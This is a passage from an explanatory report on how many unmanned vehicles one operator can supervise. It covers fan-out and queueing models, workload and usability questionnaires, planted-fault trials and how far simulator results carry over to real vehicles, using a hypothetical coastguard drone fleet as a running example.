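It is debatable whether queueing time belongs in the denominator. While one aircraft queues, the officer is working on another, and the formula has already counted that work. If waiting did no harm, each aircraft would go through a cycle of 160 seconds and need the officer for 20 of them, so one officer could keep up with eight. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports a similar result from mathematics and simulation, that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the basic fan-out. The disagreement is about what happens to a vehicle while it waits, since a survey robot can stand still with little harm but an aircraft may be drifting towards an airport.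 Cummings and Mitchell are clearly right to count time lost because the operator has not noticed a problem, since nobody is using that time for anything.

### The operator as a server

Queueing theory better explains why vehicles have to wait for the operator. It treats the operator as a server and the vehicles as customers. Utilisation is the share of time the operator is busy.

The version that suits a small fleet is the old problem of one mechanic who looks after several machines. A machine that is already waiting for the mechanic cannot break down again, so calls become rarer as the queue grows. Suppose that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages (strictly, that both follow exponential distributions). For N vehicles, utilisation ρ and the average wait W are then

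ρ = 1 − 1/S, where S is the sum of [N!/(N − n)!] × (IT/NT)ⁿ for n from 0 to N

W = N × IT/ρ − NT − IT

For the coastguard's aircraft, with the same 120 and 20 seconds, this gives:

| Aircraft | Officer busy | Average wait for each call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 64% | 16 seconds |
| 6 | 74% | 23 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 32 seconds |
| 10 | 96% | 69 seconds |

According to the basic formula, an officer with seven aircraft is always busy and no aircraft waits. In the queueing model, the same officer is idle almost a fifth of the time, yet each call waits half a minute on average because calls come in bunches. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. That rule gives a limit of five aircraft, whereas other calculations from the same two measurements gave four, seven and eight.

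Low utilisation is not necessarily safe either. *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, 2014) describes work in which performance was best at moderate utilisation and worse at both extremes. That work counted only the time when the operator was actively using the system, so an hour spent watching the screens attentively would have counted as zero utilisation.

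Average utilisation can also hide peaks in workload. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates how busy one person would be with ten robots by dividing a robot's intervention time by its running time and multiplying by ten. The estimates range from 8.5% to 30.8%, depending on the task. The paper notes that they come from trials with a single robot, and that such averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long the waits can be.

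Planners of driverless car fleets ask the reverse question of how many operators a fleet needs. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes estimates that use Erlang C, a formula call centres use to work out staffing from the number and length of calls. The formula works when calls are independent, which they would not be in an emergency that stopped every car in a city. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) deals directly with peaks in demand, using moments when an automated car joining a highway might conflict with a vehicle already on it. It defines two staffing levels, one that covers the largest number of simultaneous conflicts in a day and one that is just enough to reach a chosen reliability.

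Formulas like these become unwieldy once vehicles differ or some calls take priority. Modellers then use discrete-event simulation, in which a computer steps from one event to the next (aircraft 2 calls, the officer finishes with aircraft 1) and tracks which aircraft are waiting. Nehme and Cummings simulated mixed fleets and found that whether mixing vehicle types helped or hurt depended heavily on how it changed the operator's utilisation. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, by Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, shows that such a simulation can also include the effect of the operator's own workload on performance.

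### A simulation fitted to real operators

The most thorough test of such a simulation is in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme. Participants had eight minutes to collect objects from a building using two, four, six or eight simulated vehicles. The building then blew up, destroying any vehicles still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles lost. To pick up an object, participants had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting camera images.

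Sixty-four people took part, 16 on each of four versions of the system. The first was a basic version. The second added an aid that suggested where to look on the map and was right 70–75% of the time. In the third, idle vehicles chose their own destinations unless the operator overruled them within 15 seconds. The fourth had both additions.

The model works as follows.

1. Sort every situation a vehicle can be in into a set of states. There were 22, such as waiting for a goal or carrying an object along a known route.
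2. Log, moment by moment, the state of each vehicle and which one the operator is attending to.
3. Extract four things from the log: how a vehicle's state changes while the operator attends to it, how it changes when left alone, how long the operator takes to move on to another vehicle, and which vehicle the operator picks.
4. Simulate the mission by drawing from these samples, giving more weight to those from similar situations and similar points in the mission. The simulated operator pauses, picks a vehicle, deals with it and moves on, while the other vehicles carry on as they did in the log. Average the results of 5,000 runs.
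5. To predict a new design, edit the samples. For the map aid, the researchers shortened the searches by the time it saved in a separate trial, about five seconds. For the self-directing vehicles, they cut long idle spells to 15 seconds and inserted what vehicles normally did after receiving a goal.
6. Correct the prediction by the ratio between the real and simulated results for the basic system.

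The researchers fitted a separate model for each team size, using data only from the 16 people who used the basic system. They then predicted the average number of objects collected and vehicles lost for the other three versions. Of these 24 predictions, 22 fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the other 48 people's results.

That is a good result, though with 16 people to a version the intervals are wide, and predictions can easily fall inside them. For the version with both additions, the model predicted too many objects and too few losses at every team size. For the self-directing vehicles in teams of two, it predicted that losses would fall, but they rose. Crandall and colleagues suggest that users may have trusted the automation too much, but they have no direct evidence for this, and the model has no term for trust. A model that leaves out overtrust is likely to overestimate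 how well the more automated design performs.

All 64 people also did the same mission with simulated vehicles, so the study shows that the model can carry over from one interface to another, but it doesn't show whether the model carries over from simulation to the field.

### Task-network models of workload

The models described so far count only the operator's time. But an operator can also be overloaded for a few seconds because they have to look at two things at once. Task-network models are designed to find such moments. The best known is the US Army's IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool).

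An analyst breaks the mission into small tasks and links them in a network. Each task has a typical duration and a set of possible next tasks with their probabilities. The analyst also scores how much each task demands of vision, hearing, thought and movement, usually from 0 to 7. The software simulates the mission many times and adds up the scores of overlapping tasks.

Suppose watching the map scores 5 for vision and reading a message scores 4. An officer who does both at once has a visual load of 9. Analysts commonly treat any load above 7 as overload, since 7 is the highest score for a single task. Others set one threshold for all the channels together, or add a penalty when two tasks compete for the same channel. The analyst can also specify what the simulated officer does when overloaded, such as putting off the message.

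The threshold is a convention, so a score of 9 is not a measured breaking point. The scores are also judgements, and they leave out any task the analyst forgot. The method is better for comparing designs, for example to check whether a spoken message would remove a peak in visual load without creating one in auditory load. It is less useful for a quiet watch, which has few tasks and so tends to look easy even if the officer is struggling to stay alert.

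### Assumptions that fail in practice

Fan-out is a measure for vehicles that work independently. The coastguard's aircraft do not, because if one turns back early, the officer has to divide its stretch of coast between the others. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* notes that when the operator has to manage close coordination between robots, the work grows faster than the number of robots. In contrast, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that group commands raise fan-out, because one command spreads the interaction time over many robots. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extended fan-out to groups and found that grouping makes the operator less able to see and direct each member.

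Neglect time also depends on how many robots a person is supervising. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, ran the exploding-building mission with two to eight robots and found that the best team size was between four and six. None of four published methods consistently predicted this from the measurements taken at each team size. The basic formula's estimates rose almost linearly with the number of robots in the trial that supplied the data, because people with two robots attended to them more than necessary, which shortened neglect times, while people with eight left them alone for longer. The formula that includes waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low.

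Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose splitting neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the real fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's belief becomes less accurate. In their study, this model was more accurate than the two most common ones, both of which predicted too many robots. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same advantage in a new test setting. The idea fits what Olsen and Wood saw in their videotapes, but it means that nobody can calculate the real fan-out from the vehicle alone.

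Most of the data also come from busy operators. Sibley and colleagues point out that experiments typically give participants six or seven tasks a minute to provide a steady stream of performance to measure. Real missions include hours in which the operator has almost nothing to do, and parameters from the busy experiments may not hold during those hours.

The most dangerous assumption in a queueing model is that every vehicle needing attention joins the queue. An aircraft with an iced-over camera, or a warehouse robot that has started to misread its position, may send no alert. The average wait in the table above is then of little use, because the wait lasts until somebody happens to look. Cummings and Mitchell's 264 seconds came from half-hour sessions with people who knew researchers were watching, so the figure for a night shift could be far higher.

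The formulas assume that the operator deals with one vehicle at a time, which may underestimate how many vehicles one person can supervise. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators guiding automated vehicles past roadworks, reports that people could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one.

### What the numbers are good for

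The number of vehicles one person can supervise varies with the task. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance held up until operators had more than 16 missiles to supervise, close to the 17 aircraft found in studies of air traffic controllers. Other work on unmanned aircraft gave lower limits, and much depended on how much the operators had to do by hand. In Crandall and Cummings's trial, teams of six and eight robots collected more objects than smaller teams but also lost more robots, so the best team size depended on the value of a robot relative to an object. Nehme and Cummings object that the fan-out formulas have no link to how well the mission goes. They describe plotting the total cost of missed targets and extra aircraft against fleet size to find the range where it is lowest.

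Early in development, the models are still useful for ruling out designs. If waiting is harmful and the basic formula gives two vehicles, there is little point in designing a console for six. The models can also show a designer which improvement would help most. With 20 seconds of waiting, the coastguard's fan-out is four. Halving the interaction time with a quicker menu would raise it only to five, whereas removing the waiting would raise it to seven. An alert that officers reliably notice may therefore help more than a faster interface. Such rankings of improvements may be more reliable than the predicted numbers of vehicles. Crandall and colleagues' model correctly predicted that the map aid would help small teams more than self-directing vehicles would, even though some of its figures were inaccurate.

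The queueing table can also help the coastguard plan its first trial. It predicts trouble at around five or six aircraft, so officers should test those numbers in the simulator, with two aircraft requesting attention at the same time and a third failing without an alert.

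## How operators are measured: workload, awareness, trust and usability

When the coastguard's officers supervise five simulated aircraft, the testers have to decide what to record. They can ask the officers afterwards how the session went, quiz them during it, fit them with sensors, or time their actions. The results often conflict, because an officer may find a session easy when everything went well, but also when they missed a failure.

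### Workload questionnaires

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) for aviation in the 1980s. It is now widely used in other fields, and *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference on human–computer interaction used it.

Straight after a task, operators complete the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) by rating six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a lower number is better on every item. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) describes the original version, in which operators also pick the item that contributed more to their workload from each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times they pick an item, from 0 to 5, is its weight.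 The "raw" version drops the weights and averages the six ratings.

Suppose an officer's NASA-TLX ratings are 40 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 35 for time pressure, 35 for effort, 20 for frustration and 10 for performance. The raw score is the mean, 150/6 = 25. If the officer's weights, in the same order, are 5, 0, 4, 3, 1 and 2, the weighted score is 485/15, or about 32. A report should therefore state which version the testers used. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two versions. The raw score was sometimes more, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive to changes in the task, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick".

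The performance item causes a problem in supervision because an officer who never noticed a failure would report a lower workload than one who knew they had missed it. If the same officer knew of the missed failure and rated performance 70 instead of 10, the raw score would rise from 25 to 35.

Hart judged the NASA-TLX reliably sensitive to differences that matter, though she helped design it and reviewed only the 550 studies she had time to read. The *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* page (2025) in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database lists a test of validity from the original paper but no measure of reliability. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer, less favourable test, in which 98 people typed sentences with a single key as the computer highlighted groups of letters in turn. One group of participants worked at twice the speed of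 the other and needed about twice as many steps per letter. Yet the faster group's workload averaged 48 and the slower group's 52, a difference small enough to be chance. The ratings correlated only weakly with typing performance (−0.23). However, the six items were reasonably consistent with one another, and doing an unrelated memory task beforehand, easy or hard, did not affect the ratings.

Each person in that experiment rated only one typing speed. People tend to rate a task against others they have just done, so the scale is less likely to detect a difference between separate groups. If the coastguard wants to compare four aircraft with five, the same officers should try both, in varying order. If it tests a single console once, it will have no other rating to compare the result with.

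Testers may also want a shorter form of the NASA Task Load Index. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed ratings from 716 simulator missions by 20 F/A-18 pilots. The average of mental demand, time pressure and frustration correlated at 0.83 with the full raw score, and the average of all items except physical demand correlated at 0.98. These correlations are high partly because the short forms reuse items from the full score. Mansikka and Virtanen recommend checking the short forms against independent measures such as heart activity or performance.

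### The search for an overload threshold

Buyers want a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Hart wrote in 2006 that a useful redline was still a long way off, because ratings are relative and people adjust the scale to the range of tasks in the experiment. Grier (2015), in *Surveys in Operational Test & Evaluation*, lists 4 out of 10 as high for scales in the Cooper-Harper family, whose ratings come with written descriptions, but gives no threshold for NASA-TLX, only question marks.

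Reviews of published workload scores give reference values. Babaei and colleagues cite one by Grier of 237 papers, in which scores ranged from about 6 to 89, and another of 556 papers with an average of 42. These values can show that a score is unusual, but an unusual score does not necessarily mean that the operator was overloaded. The F/A-18 pilots averaged 43 on the raw scale after simulated air combat, while the people typing with one key averaged about 50, which probably does not mean that the typists were closer to their limits.

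*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* points out that nobody had established whether the index's ratings can sensibly be averaged. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

A contract that requires a score below 60 therefore has little basis. The coastguard could find a local limit by adding aircraft until the officers' performance drops and recording their scores at that point. The limit would hold only for that console and those officers. Hart notes that boring monitoring can produce very high workload ratings, so the limit might not reveal trouble on a quiet watch either.

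*Synthetic TLX* proposes using simulation to forecast NASA-TLX scores before anyone attempts the task. That could help designers discard poor interfaces early, but the forecasts have the same weaknesses as the ratings they predict.

### Testing what the operator knows

Mica Endsley's model divides situation awareness into three levels: knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In a freeze-and-ask test, the experimenter stops the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator's log. The coastguard might ask which aircraft is furthest north, whether any has too little fuel to finish its search, and which will reach the edge of its area first. The score is the share of correct answers, preferably broken down by level.

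The test relies on operators' memory rather than their opinions of their own awareness, so an officer who reads fuel levels off the screen when necessary may fail the fuel question and still do the job well. Repeated questions also teach officers what to watch. Testers cannot freeze a real aircraft in flight, so in field trials they may instead ask questions over the radio with the displays on and time the answers. This gives the officer an extra task.

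*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) reports that situation awareness is a common requirement for military systems, but that operational testers have no standard way to measure it. Hart found studies in which situation awareness and workload rose together, moved in opposite directions or were unrelated. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* describes a debate over whether either concept is scientifically credible, and suggests that both are nearly defined by how people measure them. If so, a claim of "85% awareness" means little without the questions used to measure it.

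Grier advises against asking operators to rate their own awareness, because they cannot report what they don't know they missed. Self-rating is, however, the easiest way to measure awareness.

### Trust and usability questionnaires

In a trust questionnaire, operators mark how far they agree with statements about whether a system is dependable or predictable, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Testers reverse the scores for unfavourable statements, then average all the scores. Trust is called calibrated when it matches the system's actual record. An average of 6 may be fair for a system that is right 99% of the time but far too high for one that is right 75% of the time, so testers need the system's record under the same conditions.

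The most common usability questionnaire is the System Usability Scale. Operators rate ten statements from 1 to 5, alternately favourable and unfavourable. Grier gives the formula as

score = 2.5 × (20 + sum of odd-numbered answers − sum of even-numbered answers)

On the System Usability Scale, an officer who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gives the console 2.5 × (20 + 20 − 10) = 75 out of 100. The scale has better statistical support than most. Grier cites an analysis of 2,324 tests that found an internal consistency of 0.91 and a correlation of 0.81 with ratings of user-friendliness. But that correlation is between two measures of opinion. The ninth statement is "I felt very confident using the system", so confidence can contribute up to 10 of the 100 points.

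NASA developed a modified version after astronauts testing spacecraft questioned the original wording. According to NASA slides, the scale was meant mainly for consumer products and should be used with objective data such as completion times and errors.

### A rating scale for vehicle displays

Test pilots have long used the Cooper-Harper scale to rate how an aircraft handles, working through a flowchart to a number from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays* (Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) adapts it to rate displays for operators who see their vehicles only on a screen. The operator answers up to three questions: whether the mission task can be completed safely, whether the display helps with it, and whether the display supports replanning. A "no" leads to a short list of faults, each with its own rating. Critical information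 that is missing or cannot be found rates a 10, and an alert that does not draw attention in time rates an 8. A display rated 9 or 10 must be redesigned, while one rated 1 or 2 is acceptable.

Sixty students tried the scale after supervising either one simulated aircraft or four simulated ground robots for 15 minutes. Those who had made few or no errors with the display had about six times the odds of choosing a better rating category, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 20. The ratings were not significantly related to an experimenter's grading of mission performance. Most of the participants who found faults said the scale had helped. Donmez and colleagues did not compare it with other methods, such as an expert review, and they recommend collecting objective measures as well.

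With a version worded for the particular mission, nine people reported that they could not place the ground robots' destinations accurately. Nobody reported this serious flaw with the general version. A buyer with only a few operators available should probably use the specific wording, even though many participants found it long.

An early draft included a rating for "change blindness", meaning failure to see that something on the display has changed, but nobody chose it. Donmez and colleagues suggest that it overlapped with the rating for poor alerts, and they replaced it with one for poor support when switching tasks. A simpler explanation may be that people can't report a change they didn't see. The flowchart's first question has a similar weakness, because an officer who missed a failure may well answer that the mission was safe.

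### Heart, breathing, voice and eyes

Sensors can record signs of workload continuously without interrupting the operator. As mental load rises, the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly, breathing tends to quicken, the voice may rise in pitch and the pupils widen. These signals have other causes too. Pupils widen in a dim room, standing up raises the heart rate, and talking changes breathing, so testers record each person at rest and look for changes from that baseline. Researchers have used sensors to estimate workload even in an outdoor drone-swarm exercise for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

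Sensors have not proved clearly better than questionnaires for measuring workload. Mansikka and Virtanen, drawing on earlier work with fighter pilots, say that questionnaire ratings were as sensitive, valid and reliable as physiological measures, especially in simulators. Babaei and colleagues cite research in which various workload measures each seemed reliable and responded to changes in the task, but did not agree with one another. Testers have no rule for deciding which measure is right when an officer's heart rate suggests strain and the questionnaire does not.

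Eye tracking is more directly useful for supervision because it records when an officer last looked at each aircraft. A long gap is a clear warning that the officer may have lost track of an aircraft, but a recent glance is weaker evidence of awareness, since an officer may look straight at a frozen camera image and mistake it for calm sea.

### Timing what operators do

Behavioural measures need planted faults, so that the simulator's log shows exactly when each one began. Time to notice runs from that moment to the operator's first sign of recognising the fault, such as a spoken report. Time to a correct intervention runs from the same moment to the command that deals with the fault. If operators notice quickly but take three minutes to send the right command, the controls or the training need more work than the alerts.

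Testers also count missed interventions, where the operator sends no correct command before a preset deadline, and unnecessary ones, where the operator interrupts a vehicle that was working correctly. They need both counts because, in a coastal search, an operator who recalls every aircraft at the first doubt will have no missed interventions but will search very little of the coast.

Reliance is how often the operator goes along with the machine. An operator's reliance rate can match the machine's accuracy even when the operator is poor at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations and 70 are right. An officer who accepts 70 at random will, on average, accept 49 of the right ones and reject 9 of the wrong ones, making 58 good decisions, fewer than the 70 that would come from accepting everything. Another officer who also accepts 70, of which 65 are right and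 5 are wrong, makes 90 good decisions. Testers should therefore report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

Military testers have often asked for opinions on things they could have measured. In Grier's review of surveys from operational tests, 35% of the questions concerned performance and function, such as whether the GPS was accurate.

### A trial with good ratings and slow detection

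Suppose ten coastguard officers each supervise five simulated aircraft for 90 minutes. Each officer faces four planted faults. Two are lost radio links, which set off an alert. In the other two, a camera ices over without an alert, and the aircraft keeps flying and reporting an empty sea.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, raw | 31 out of 100 |
| System Usability Scale | 82 out of 100 |
| Trust questionnaire | 6.1 out of 7 |
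| Lost links noticed | 20 of 20, after 8 seconds on average |
| Iced cameras noticed | 12 of 20, after 4 minutes on average |

The questionnaires suggest that operators found the console comfortable and liked it, but they missed eight of the 20 iced cameras. The four-minute average detection time is too favourable because it covers only the 12 they noticed. If the other eight aircraft flew on for an average of 30 minutes until the session ended, the average time with an undetected fault was (12 × 4 + 8 × 30)/20 = 14.4 minutes. At 100 km/h, an aircraft covers 24 km of coast in that time, and the log records all of it as searched.

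The officers noticed 12 of 20 faults, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 81%. The real uncertainty is larger because each officer supplied two of the results. An officer who has found one iced camera will also start looking for others, so each officer's first silent fault is the fairest test. Four faults in 90 minutes is far more than a working officer would expect, so the test probably overstates the detection rate in service.

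NASA's *Usability, Workload, & Error* (2023) offers a way to choose which faults to plant. Analysts go through a task step by step, list the errors a user could make and work out the consequence of each. Complex or frequent tasks that could lead to a catastrophe then get more rigorous testing.

### Confidence and the ability to correct

In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after about 35 hours at sea. Donmez and colleagues use the case to illustrate poor alerting. Shortly after departure, the ship's GPS lost its satellite signal and began estimating the position. Nobody in the crew knew, because the display showed the change only with a very small indicator among other information, and the alarm sounded briefly in a room away from the watch officer. If the crew had filled out questionnaires an hour before the grounding, they would probably have reported a manageable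 workload, good awareness and confidence in the GPS.

The operators were confident and did not act because they did not know about the fault. Confidence can also grow while the ability to correct failures declines, because months of smooth running give an operator good reason to trust a system but no practice in dealing with its failures. The fault-diagnosis experiment by Manzey and colleagues showed a similar loss of manual skill.

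To correct a system, an operator has to notice the error, understand it and send the right command in time. Only a trial in which the system goes wrong can test this. Confidence ratings are still worth collecting. The coastguard could ask officers beforehand how quickly they would spot an iced camera, then compare their answers with the times in the log. Low confidence also matters because officers who distrust reliable automation may keep overriding it.

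### Recent US guidance and the proposed standard

Between 2014 and 2017 the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) issued four memoranda on surveys. According to its *Guidance Archive*, a 2019 memorandum on testing human-system interaction has replaced all four. For developmental testing, which comes before operational testing, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises recommendations from the Pentagon's chief AI office. Under these recommendations, evaluators should check how well operators can predict what the system will do and whether they know its limits. They should measure situation awareness by more than self-report, and leave situation awareness out of the plan if there is no funding to measure it properly. They should compare operators' trust with the system's performance across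 operating conditions, and measure workload in both normal and abnormal situations. To judge the training, they should test representative operators, not engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews.

The summary has no separate entry for how quickly operators notice and correct the system's errors, although its items on limits and trust come close to covering this. According to the summary, some topics need new survey scales, and testers have no ready-made measures for the effect of a system's explanations. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out separate procedures for operational testing.

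The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Proposed Standard* (2025), on testing people and AI systems together, would have evaluators examine whether people can work with the AI to reach their goals, whether they detect its errors and react appropriately, and how its presence changes their own performance. To test how officers handle errors, the coastguard would have to plant faults like the iced cameras. To measure the change in performance, it would also need a comparison group of officers working without the automation.

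The proposal does not cover tests of the AI alone, which others would have to carry out. Its planned contents include scenarios, metrics and a testing approach that follows the human readiness levels (HRLs), so it could supply some of the method that the HRL standard lacks. When HFES posted it in August 2025, a 12-person working group was still preparing the outline. The proposal set no minimum number of planted errors and no time limit for catching them.

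## Simulator experiments, and how far their results carry over to real vehicles

Researchers mostly study supervision with simulated vehicles, partly because faults are easier to create in a simulator. A tester can simulate ice on an aircraft's camera with a keystroke, but doing the same in flight over the sea means degrading a real aircraft on purpose, with a safety crew ready to take over. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a survey of research on people working with autonomous systems, gives the complexity of the real tasks as another reason.

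The coastguard can learn a lot from a simulator about which of two consoles is better, but less about how quickly officers will react at sea. Few researchers have measured how much reaction times in a simulator differ from those at sea.

### What simulators do well

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on testing robots. Among those that focused mainly on the test environment, 43 concerned simulation and 13 concerned real-world tests. Simulated crashes damage nothing, and a computer can rerun the same tests after every software update, which suits vehicles whose software changes weekly.

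Simulators also allow fair comparisons, because officers using two different consoles can face the same gust of wind at the same point in a scenario, whereas conditions at sea vary from day to day. But an officer who has already experienced the gust will expect it, so testers need a stock of equally difficult scenarios, and each officer should see each one only once.

A third strength of simulators is that they can represent large fleets. Podevijn et al. (2016), in *Investigating the effect of the reality gap on the human psychophysiological state*, point out that gathering enough real robots for a swarm often takes too much money and time. Most studies of how people interact with swarms have therefore shown participants simulated robots on a computer screen.

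Simulators range from a browser window to a room full of equipment. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), a participant acts as mission commander and protects a convoy with three semi-autonomous aircraft that search for missile sites. The commander has to use three 70-inch displays and a touchscreen table to follow the convoy's condition, the aircraft's movements and the decisions of the three aircraft operators. These operators are computer programs that can be set to make poor decisions but will not mishear or resent an order, so the job may be unrealistic even though the displays are impressive.

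### Drones that vanish in seven-second clips

The number of vehicles an operator supervises can change during a mission, for example when some fail or others join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how such changes affect workload. Thirty-four participants recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. One drone vanished two to four seconds into each clip. The participants then reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

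Sixteen participants saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by no more than two between clips. Each possible change appeared four times, for a total of 100 clips, or just under 12 minutes of footage. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24, which changed by up to 16 drones at a time.

Small changes in swarm size made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm changed by eight drones or more, accuracy was lower after an increase and higher after a decrease than in clips where the swarm had stayed the same size. People rated their workload the same or lower after a small increase, and the same or higher after a small decrease, compared with when the swarm had been that size all along. These workload differences disappeared when the swarm changed by eight drones or more.

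Hunt and colleagues conclude that small reductions in the number of drones leave a "workload residue", that small increases ease people in, and that large changes reset them. A simpler explanation is that people who rate their workload every few seconds may stay close to their last answer. Someone who has just given 12 drones a 5 may well give 10 drones a 5 too, which looks like leftover workload, while a much larger change would make them think again. Several participants said they felt relieved when the number fell, which is hard to reconcile with a large residue. Skipping the rating after some of the clips would help separate the two explanations.

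The online setting adds some noise. To take part, people had to name the right colour at least three times out of seven in a practice round and vary their workload ratings. With four colours to choose from, about a quarter of people guessing every time would meet the colour requirement.

Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add drones gradually and to use larger changes to clear the residue. Adding drones gradually seems sensible, but the larger changes should only be reductions, because large increases lowered accuracy and participants described them as stressful. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often report a missing drone, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The experiment measures how well people keep track of many moving objects, which is only part of supervision.

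### Levels of automation and over-reliance

Simulators have been most useful for comparing amounts of automation while holding everything else constant. In an experiment by Chen and Joyner (2009), which Chen and colleagues summarise, participants worked as gunners, finding and firing at targets, while also looking after an unmanned ground vehicle and answering occasional messages from the crew. Some drove the vehicle remotely, while others managed a semi-autonomous one or only monitored it. Doing several demanding tasks at once overloaded participants and made their performance worse. When the vehicle was more autonomous, they could concentrate on the harder work and step in only when necessary.

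Automation can also help operators understand their vehicles. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation by Stubbs and colleagues (2008) in which a program acted as an intermediary between the operators and a team of exploration robots, helping with the planning and supervising the less capable robots. Participants who had it explored more efficiently than those without it and had a more accurate idea of what the robots could do.

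Time pressure reduces some of these benefits. In Cummings and Guerlain's missile experiment, which put the limit at 16 missiles per operator, participants had to choose a missile to redirect to a new target while messages interrupted them, and they often picked one that was good enough instead of the best. Training does not remove the problem. In work by Mosier and colleagues (2007), aeroplane pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they relied on the most noticeable cues and ignored others. An officer with a few seconds to veto an aircraft's plan would probably also check only what stands out on the screen.

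Manzey and colleagues found over-reliance and a loss of manual skill in their fault-diagnosis experiment, so they recommended medium levels of automation where operators need to keep their manual skills. Medium automation limits the size of the fleet, since every extra request for approval takes up the operator's time.

Most participants in these studies were not professional operators. Trained military crews give better evidence, as in Mansikka and Virtanen's workload study, whose fighter pilots knew the job, had long since learned the controls, and flew about 36 simulator missions each. But each pilot flew a single aircraft, so the study does not show how a trained crew copes with several.

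### Long quiet watches

Simulator sessions are usually much shorter than a working shift.

| Experiment | Participants | Vehicles per person | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and colleagues | 34, recruited online | 4 to 24 drones | Clips of 7 seconds |
| Crandall and colleagues | 64 | 2 to 8 robots | Missions of 8 minutes |
| Donmez and colleagues | 60 students | 1 aircraft or 4 ground robots | 15 minutes |
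| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 | 4 strike aircraft | About half an hour |

Chen and colleagues warn that when automation makes every decision, the supervisor's job becomes a vigilance task, a long wait for a rare signal. Operators then grow complacent and make mistakes. A half-hour experiment is too short to test this properly, although Cummings and Mitchell's participants already failed to notice problems for minutes at a time.

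A proper test would be expensive. Suppose the coastguard wants to know how often officers notice an iced-over camera during a quiet eight-hour night. Each officer can supply only one result, because only the first silent fault is a fair test. If the true rate is around 60%, estimating it to within 15 percentage points takes about 41 officers, or 328 hours in the simulator. Testers cannot shorten the sessions, because they are studying the effect of those hours of boredom. The simulator would still be far cheaper than flying real aircraft for 41 nights.

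### Same ranking or same values

Researchers who compare driving simulators with real roads distinguish two kinds of validity. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as reality. It has relative validity if the differences between conditions go in the same direction as in reality, or have a similar relative size, even though the values are wrong. For a buyer, relative validity means that the design that does better in the simulator also does better in use.

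Suppose officers try two consoles, and testers record how long they take to notice a lost radio link.

| | In the simulator | At sea |
|---|---|---|
| Console A | 20 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Console B | 35 seconds | 75 seconds |

Officers take 1.75 times as long with console B as with console A in the simulator, and 1.67 times as long at sea. The simulator therefore has good relative validity, and a designer can safely use its results to choose A. Its absolute validity is poor, so if the coastguard requires officers to notice within 60 seconds, both consoles pass in the simulator but B fails at sea.

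*Simulator Validity*, a review of driving research, concludes that behaviour in simulators approximates behaviour on the road but does not exactly match it. It finds simulators valid for several measures, including speed, lane position, the start of braking and divided attention. Divided attention is the closest of these to a supervisor's work, though a supervisor's attention is divided for hours rather than the few seconds typical of driving.

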